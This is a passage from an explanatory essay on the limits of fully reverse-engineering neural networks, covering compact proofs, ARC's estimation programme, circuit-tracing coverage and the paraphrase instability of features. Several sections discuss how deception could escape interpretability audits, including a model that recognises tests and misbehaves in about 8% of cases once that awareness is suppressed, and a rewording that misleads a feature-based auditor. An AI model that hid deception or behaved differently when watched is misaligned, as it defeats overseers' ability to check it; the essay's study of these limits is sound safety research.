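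To do the same for a network, someone would have to search the explanations of each length for the most accurate one. De Rooij and Vitányi found this kind of search difficult and slow even for the objects they studied. It would also give only an upper limit on the length needed at each error rate, because a better search might find a shorter explanation.

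## Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

The compression argument compares the length of an explanation with the length of the weight file. In the discussion under Bushnaq's remarks about the Toyota Corolla, someone who had worked on proofs about neural networks replied that an explanation should instead shorten the record of every calculation the network makes when it runs on all of its training data. Sharkey had a similar record in mind, but no formal way to measure how far an explanation shortens it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal method, which is to turn the explanation into a proof that the network performs well and measure the proof.

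### Short to write down, long to check

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. Someone who doesn't know how such a network works can still prove how accurate it is by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations.

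The same design needs only 512 more weights to handle 20 numbers instead of four. These weights are for the extra positions, and they make the weight file 6% larger. But there are now 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible inputs, so a record of all the runs would be far too long for anyone to produce. Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all would take about 2⁷⁰ (a billion trillion) times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3.

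An explanation as long as the weight file can be an enormous compression relative to that record. It would still take just as long to read, so the new measure changes what counts as progress but doesn't make the third premise of the compression argument any less true.

### What a compact proof is

The claim to be proved has the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

The proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short and works for every network of the same design, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

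Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but the longest proof, while the bound b = 0 requires no work. Without understanding the network, one can also run half of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which guarantees about half the accuracy for half the work. By this measure, an explanation is useful if it leads to a higher bound for the same work, or the same bound for less work. A compact proof is one that takes much less computation to check than running every input.

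The proof's length reflects only the work of checking it. Gross told the podcast host Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that it does not include the time researchers spend studying the network. The measure therefore concerns the size of an explanation and does not affect the complexity argument, which is about finding one.

### Proofs for the largest of four numbers

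The attention head in each trained transformer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive. If the input is 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 gets about 53% of the attention, so the model outputs 30. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

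The first shortcut uses the fact that attention mixes the numbers together. Gross and colleagues prove, for example, that the network must get the input 30, 12, 25, 7 right if it gets right all the simpler inputs that have 30 as their largest number, end in 7, and contain only one other number, either 12 or 25. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and one other, so a program can go through them all quickly.

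Shorter proofs must check even fewer cases. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so these proofs group them together and check only the worst case among them. They count inputs in which another number comes close to the largest as wrong. The table gives averages for the 151 transformers.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
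| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

With 34 million operations, someone who knew nothing about the mechanism could run the network on only about four of the 16.8 million inputs.

The last two rows differ only in whether the proof combines quantities that vary together before taking the worst case. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B. Together they always contribute 10. Adding each part's worst case gives 0, because it combines the first part's value in case B with the second part's value in case A. Knowing which quantities vary together makes it possible to combine them first, which doubles the guarantee in the last row and adds almost nothing to the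 proof's length.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They measure how much each leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it takes from the network without explaining why they have those values. A proof that runs every input treats the network as a table of 64 scores for each input, which is about a billion unexplained numbers. The proof that checks three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000, which is a tiny fraction of that but still more than the network's 8,320 weights.

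They also applied the strategies to 604 other transformers, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The second proof in the table guarantees 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for these lengths (with numbers up to 63), and it takes less than two minutes even for 20 numbers.

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees overall. Gross and colleagues offer two interpretations: either the networks can't be compressed without loss, so any shorter account must lose information, as the compression argument would predict, or the researchers still don't fully understand the networks. Some evidence supports the second interpretation. Among short proofs that treat attention as depending only on the number attended to, guarantees were better for the networks in which this was closer to the truth. But a gap in understanding and a real limit on compression would both weaken the guarantees, and the experiments don't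 distinguish between them.

A proof of accuracy also covers less than full reverse-engineering. It requires a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what people ask a language model. A guarantee of 95% accuracy also does not show what the network does on the other 5% of inputs.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Any simple explanation of a network leaves part of it unexplained, such as many small numbers that seem to play no part in the task. In practice these numbers hardly matter because they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

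Suppose a thousand errors are left over, each of size 0.01. They add up to about 0.3 if their signs are unrelated, but to 10 if they all have the same sign. Ruling out the second case requires looking at every error, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. In these transformers, the table that determines attention is the product of four matrices, and a short proof would simplify each matrix separately instead of multiplying them out. Slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give an example in which the actual leftover error is about 1.8, but a bound built up matrix by matrix is about 97, which is too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

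This resembles incompressibility. A thousand random signs have no description much shorter than a list of them, and the proof grows because it has to go through that list. But nobody needs to know the individual signs. The short description "a thousand errors of size 0.01, with no pattern" covers everything that matters about them, and only the proof that there is no pattern is hard to shorten. Facts about balloons are different because leaving them out would make a model worse.

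Noise that serves no function can also be removed, at least in principle. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that train networks further to suppress it. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere in the network, so one can't simply set it to zero. When a network stores its features as random, almost perpendicular directions, proving that they barely interfere means comparing every pair, and 10,000 directions form about 50 million pairs. Gross thinks one would have to arrange the directions systematically so that a shorter check is enough.

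He said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The paper is less hopeful and speculates that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. Both views are guesses based on very small models.

### Modular addition and larger networks

The transformers that find the largest number have no layers of ordinary neurons, which are harder to handle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a network that has such a layer. Its task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so for 40 and 30 the answer is 11. The network has 512 neurons and about 180,000 weights in the parts it uses.

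Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn numbers into angles, as on a clock face, and that the neurons double these angles. They had established the doubling by running all the inputs, without explaining how the neurons do it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

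where φ runs from −π to π and k is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area, much as students approximate an integral by hand.

Knowing the integral makes a short proof possible, because one can bound the error of the rectangles from their widths alone, without trying any inputs. The table compares this bound with the true error for the four values of k that one network uses. An error of 100% would mean the explanation was useless.

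| k, as a multiple of 2π/59 | True error | Error guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

So the account of the neurons is accurate, but the short proof overstates their error by a factor of 11 to 16. Yip and colleagues attribute the overstatement to their own incomplete understanding. They know no quick way to account for how errors partly cancel when rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap in the next. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron fitted the basic pattern, and the true error in those networks was below 10% for most values of k. The guarantee covers the layer of neurons, not the accuracy of the whole network.

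Yip and colleagues aim for proofs whose length is proportional to the number of weights. They regard this as the lower limit, since proving something about particular weights requires reading them. A proof about a model with a trillion weights would then take at least a trillion steps. A computer could check it easily, but that wouldn't address the worry that people can't grasp a text that long.

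*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommended compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers find by other methods, because a good grade requires both accuracy and simplicity. Gross has also outlined a way to apply compact proofs to larger models, starting from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. As he described it to Filan, one would record the crosscoder's features for every item in a dataset, compute the accuracy those features imply, and then bound how far the features are from the network's real activations. The last step saves work only if one can bound each feature's effect separately and combine the results. That assumes features interact in simple ways, which a proof would test.

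### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees and settling for estimates that are typically right may be a way around structureless errors. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued this approach since Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They start from the principle that one should treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For the thousand errors of size 0.01, this gives a total of about 0.3 instead of 10. If the errors do line up, the estimate is wrong, but someone can then point out the pattern so that the estimate can be corrected.

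Testing a network on random inputs is likely to miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in ten million, a test on 100,000 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore calls for "mechanistic" estimates, which are derived from the weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The post acknowledges that nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely.

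The centre's current goal is to do at least as well as random testing for the same amount of computation, and it can do this on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, summary statistics such as the mean and variance of the neurons' values. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random testing over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was even greater for rare outputs.

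Random networks are the easy case, though, because their weights are independent, as the estimator assumes. Training adds structure, which researchers have to find and supply to the estimator. According to the Alignment Research Center, researchers do not yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial example. Its current idea is to express structure through short programs. For AlphaZero, the advice given to the estimator might be the training recipe, which is short but slow to run, followed by longer programs that run faster.

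### The no-coincidence conjecture

The programme assumes that whenever a network does something surprising, there is some structure to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits of logic gates: if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why.

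In February 2025, Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. Call a circuit special if no input that ends in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice, such that

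- for every special circuit, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Suppose n is 10. Then 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, which is why being special would be a coincidence. A circuit that flips every bit is still special, because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and the advice for it only has to include that fact.

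Deciding whether a circuit is special is co-NP-hard, like the verification problems for neural networks. This follows from a circuit built around a logical formula with n variables. The circuit reads the first n bits as a setting of the variables and flips the last n bits unless that setting makes the formula true. It is special exactly when no setting makes the formula true.

That doesn't refute the conjecture, because V is allowed to make mistakes. It could accept every circuit built this way, whether or not the formula can be true, since such circuits are a tiny share of all random ones. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, V would have to reject every non-special circuit that could be randomly generated, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, according to Neyman's post. Most researchers doubt that NP = co-NP, but that isn't a reason to doubt the 99% version.

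V therefore checks a reason that falls short of a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest at random has about a 37% chance of being special, so being special would no longer be surprising. V has to accept such circuits once the advice points out the untouched bits, although most of them are not special.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if it is true, nobody can settle it using the usual axioms of mathematics, though someone might still find a program V that seems to work. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

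Both arguments against full reverse-engineering would still apply if the conjecture were true. The conjecture implies that advice exists, but not that it can be found quickly. The advice may be longer than the circuit, though the Alignment Research Center suspects that advice roughly proportional to the circuit's size would always be enough. The advice also doesn't have to make sense to people. The centre says it does not seek explanations that humans can understand, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. If true, the conjecture would rule out the more radical worry that some networks work for no reason that anyone could state or check.

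Finding the reason may be especially hard once a network has been trained. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. Training might in theory produce weights that are scrambled in this way. The centre therefore hopes to watch networks during training and record structure as it appears.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

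*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, presents a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for full understanding. The largest network that the Center's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

The set contains four families of networks, each with its own task. The centre has spent the longest on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, reading one number at a time and updating a few neurons at each step. Both the network with 32 parameters and the one with 432 belong to this family. The centre judges explanations by a method it calls surprise accounting. It adds up the bits for each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise, plus the bits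 for any part of the network's accuracy that is still surprising given the explanation. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the network.

The smallest network the researchers describe from this family has two neurons and ten weights. It takes lists of two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output follows a different linear rule in each of six input regions, so one can check each region separately.

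| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That two coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

These facts are enough to calculate the error rate almost exactly, which would take tens of thousands of tries with random testing. The 40 bits are plausibly about as much information as training had to put into the network, so the researchers count this network as understood. For the network with 32 weights, four neurons and lists of three numbers, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions and roughly matched the efficiency of random testing.

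The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others hold the largest number with one position left out. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and nobody at the centre could use the partial account to estimate accuracy as well as random testing does. Two readers have since described more of the mechanism, but both called their accounts incomplete.

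The Alignment Research Center sets a high standard, and some people would say they already understand this network well enough. Still, neither of the two arguments predicts the difficulty. The weights fit on a page, and 16 neurons have only 65,536 subsets, so a computer could quickly try every circuit on a given input. A record of what the network does could be much larger, because over ten steps its neurons can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, each with its own linear rule.

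## Explanations that leave part of the model out

The complexity and compression arguments are both about complete explanations. An explanation that covers only part of a model can be far shorter and easier to find. Its value depends on its purpose and on what it leaves out.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Greenblatt estimated that a complete manual for a 10-terabyte model would take up about 10 terabytes. Sharkey replied that different uses need different amounts of explanation. Auditing a model for deception might only require recognising when the circuits for deception are active, which could mean explaining only 0.0001% of the network. Other uses might require explaining nearly all of it. In a model with a trillion weights, 0.0001% is a million weights, which would fill about a thousand pages, few enough for a person to read.

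The auditor still has to know which million weights to read. Finding a circuit for deception tells the auditor something important even if they understand little else about the model, but finding none tells them much less, because the circuit could be in a part that nobody has explained. In a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said that researchers might understand 90% of a model and the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Some hopes for interpretability depend on ruling things out. For example, Amodei suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developers forbid.

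Greenblatt had considered an idea like Sharkey's in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The idea was to explain only the components that matter for safety, but to a very high standard. He doubted that anyone could explain those components that well without understanding the others.

According to the rare-case objection, a summary loses unusual cases first, and the risks often lie in those cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott give two examples of explanations that covered less than they seemed to. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a convincing pattern. The pattern disappeared when they used sentences from another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task. Those components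 did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

The objection is more serious when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model flatters its users every day, an explanation of its ordinary behaviour may well include the cause. But if it deceives people only when a rare opportunity arises, such an explanation could miss the deception entirely.

### What a share of performance leaves out

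A common way to measure an explanation's completeness is to run it. Researchers replace part of the model with what the explanation says that part does, and see how much worse the model predicts text. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The result is usually a percentage:

share recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss).

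Suppose the original loss is 2 (a perplexity of about 7). Removing the part raises the loss to 10 (a perplexity of about 22,000), and putting the explanation in its place gives a loss of 2.4. The share recovered is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95%. This doesn't show that the explanation is nearly complete, because removing the part did so much damage that even a crude explanation would score well.

Greenblatt therefore preferred to measure an explanation by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. Suppose 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can fully predict text, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by 30%. The original model has 0.3 of avoidable loss, and the explanation has 0.7. Cutting 0.7 to 0.3 takes about 2.4 tenfold increases, or roughly 240 times as much compute. The explanation that recovers 95% performs like a model trained with 0.4%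 of the original's compute.

| Share recovered | Loss | Compute needed to train an equally good model, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.008 | 84% |
| 99% | 2.08 | 22% |
| 98% | 2.16 | 6% |
| 95% | 2.40 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.02% |

Greenblatt concluded from similar arithmetic that an explanation of GPT-4 would have to recover about 99% to account for what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. The explanations available in 2023 recovered far less. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, were among the best-understood mechanisms in language models. The participants guessed that the simple account of these heads would recover 10–20% of what they contribute. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. A broad description of it recovered 77%, and a more specific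 one recovered 30–40%.

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that 99% was necessary. He thought that GPT-4's advantage lay mostly in a few crucial places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, and that an explanation could concentrate on those. He also pointed out that some of the lost performance may come from the test itself. Replacing one part gives the rest of the model inputs unlike any it received in training, so even a good explanation can score badly.

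In the comments, one researcher observed that with existing methods, a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99%. The researcher guessed that this is because models really are messy, as the compression argument suggests. Another commenter thought the methods were too primitive.

Converting the loss to compute can still understate how much an explanation leaves out. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on an obscure fact, such as the year an institution was founded. Without the fact, a model has to guess among about 500 years, which adds 6.2 nats to the loss on that token but only 0.006 to the average. An explanation could leave out all of these facts, which may make up much of what the model has stored, and still recover 99.9% of the loss, or 88% in terms of compute.

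An explanation can recover all of a model's performance and still miss part of the mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that circuits often contain the equivalent of OR gates, which typically connect several backup paths for the same function. A circuit with only one of these paths gives the right output, but switching off that path would not stop a dangerous behaviour. Checking whether a circuit is complete in this sense can take a lot of computation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* states that the completeness test proposed by Wang and colleagues involves searching the space of circuits, the kind of search that is intractable according to the complexity argument.

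### How much circuit tracing explains

Much recent work on language models uses a replacement network, a sparser and more readable network that researchers train to imitate part of a model and then interpret in its place. Sparse autoencoders are one type, and transcoders are another. A transcoder takes the same input as a layer of neurons and is trained to reproduce the layer's output using features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute directly to later layers. For a small 18-layer language model, their largest version had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

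With these features in place of the neurons, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original 98.7% of the time, but on a much narrower set of prompts. A single coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which prompts it came from.

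To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever corrections are needed to make the replacement's output exactly right. They then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The corrections appear in it as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Two scores measure how much of the graph is free of them:

- The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, not from error nodes.
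- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt.

On one sample prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at each step is explained, the explained share falls to 64% after two steps and 41% after four. Ordinary transcoders, which work on one layer at a time, need longer paths. On the same prompt, they had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

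A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. The table shows what pruning loses for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

All of this explains one token of output. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

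In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, and found the Dallas circuit, among other results. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers at five organisations have collaborated to replicate and extend the method.

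One large gap was attention. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the graphs to cover attention and lists many open questions.

Another failure supports the rare-case objection. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled words and random capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The replacement model was trained on ordinary text and worked badly on such unusual text. People who attack models choose unusual inputs on purpose, so coverage measured on typical prompts may be a poor guide to coverage on attacks.

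Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that the replacement works the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small changes inside both. The effects were still similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### When the wording changes

An auditor who reads features to decide whether a request is dangerous needs them to stay the same when someone rephrases the request. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which they change. The features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen indicated that topic. After a small change of wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

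Ladner and Althoff tested replacement networks for five families of models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. For a minor change, they replaced one word with a synonym, and for a major change, a language model rewrote the sentence. They then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one, so two sets that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average score over each model's layers.

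| Model | Replacement network | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
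| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap was 0.27 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.05 after a full rewrite. These scores come from a search for damaging paraphrases, and a better search could find lower ones.

Such changes could come from the replacement network or from the model itself. To measure the replacement's contribution, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits in small vision models. At each layer, they took a region containing the model's internal states for all the paraphrases they tried of a sentence. The verifier then proved a limit on how far any number in the replacement's output could be from its correct value anywhere in that region.

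In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer. In the first layer, the proven limit on the gap for the sparse autoencoder was just under 1, about as much as paraphrasing changed the model's own activations. The gap was so much larger in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there mean much. A conservative verifier can overestimate the gap, but the largest errors they actually found also grew in later layers.

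When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder with a penalty on errors across the whole region instead of only on the original sentences, the proven limit for one layer of GPT-2 fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder was also easier to read, with an average of 14 active features, 81% fewer than before. But they could only prove that two or three of the top 20 features would stay active under paraphrase.

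They attribute this remaining instability to GPT-2, whose own next-token prediction changed after 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model interprets a reworded sentence differently, a faithful replacement should have different active features, so the overlap scores don't measure how unfaithful the replacements are. The scores do show that an auditor can't assume a label read from one sentence applies to another with the same meaning.

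The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. Linking them into a guarantee for the whole of GPT-2 would require larger regions, about five times as large in the layer Ladner and Althoff retrained. They note that even a perfectly faithful replacement might be incomplete, because it might have no feature for some dangerous concept. They consider it a useful warning sign if the error stays large despite training, because the replacement then probably has too few features.

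### Giving up on completeness

Nanda once hoped that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In May 2025 he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he no longer did. He argued that researchers can find evidence of deception but that proving its absence seems incredibly hard, and that nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

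A commenter suggested that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could get around the problem by running only that part, which would leave out any deception in the rest. In the example with a loss of 2, a replacement that recovered 99.9% would be about as good as a model trained with 84% of the compute, so people might well use it. At 95%, it would be far too weak to be useful. Another commenter knew of no explanation that covered more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

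Another objection is that running an explanation may involve computation that people haven't understood. A replacement network passes on exact numbers, which can carry information that the features' labels don't describe. Many rules that each make sense alone could also combine in ways that nobody expected.

By July 2025, Nanda thought the realistic aim was to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other methods, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview. A monitor that detects a concept nine times out of ten has a one in 100,000 chance of missing it five times in a row, if its misses are unrelated, but it will always miss a concept that is among the 10% it can't detect at all.

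In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had reduced their errors, but could not tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team now chooses tasks on which success or failure is clear.

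Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing misalignment tests, but it was also good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, which required only a rough understanding of that one direction. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

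The team thinks that more time and investment might still achieve complete reverse-engineering, so its change of course is weak evidence for either argument. The change shows that well-funded researchers expected better results elsewhere, which could be true even if a complete explanation exists and someone could find it.

Some people think the team gave up too soon. One commenter complained that researchers who judge every project by its likely impact rarely make fundamental discoveries, and another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if interpretability research has to compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

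### Explanations that AI systems write and search

Another response is to keep the goal of a complete explanation and have AI systems do the work. Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement network has 30 million features. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years, but many copies of an AI system could divide the work. Nanda suggests that AI systems could perhaps inspect every feature in detail, and says he can't predict what "thousands of years" of such work in a data centre would achieve.

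AI systems already label features by summarising the text that activates them, but the labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ameisen and colleagues made such mistakes when they labelled features for addition. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered this only because they could check all 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and there is no comparable list of inputs to check for a feature related to refusing requests.

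Automatic scoring of labels does not solve this problem. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights scored about as well as those trained on real models. A random model has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't show that the labels describe anything a model has learned. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also warns that a language model used to put activations into words can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report.

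Recent evidence on AI systems as safety researchers is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But in *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

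Writing a manual for a large model would require both improving scores and judging explanations. AI systems could probably improve anything that has a reliable score, such as the share of the model's performance that an explanation recovers. Deciding whether an explanation describes the real mechanism, or which of several explanations is best, is more like judging proposals.

People could check a sample of the manual themselves. If someone examines 300 entries chosen at random and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong. In a manual with 30 million entries, almost 300,000 could still be wrong. If a single entry hid a plan to deceive, the sample would have a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Sampling can therefore show that a manual is mostly correct, but the rare-case objection still applies.

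Whether an unread manual serves its purpose depends on the question. If someone asks why a model refused a particular request, an AI system can find the relevant pages, and a person can read them and test the answer by changing the model's activations. The person doesn't have to trust the system or, as with any large reference book, read the rest of the manual.

If someone asks whether the model would ever deceive its users and the system reports that it found nothing, no short list of pages can confirm this. The person would have to trust the AI system that did the search, which may have the same faults as the model it examined. A proof that a simple program could check would remove the need for trust, but so far researchers have compact proofs only for very small networks. Greenblatt made a stronger argument in 2023, that even if researchers had explained 100% of a model as a huge program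 in which every variable and part was understandable, the parts might still interact in a way that amounted to scheming.
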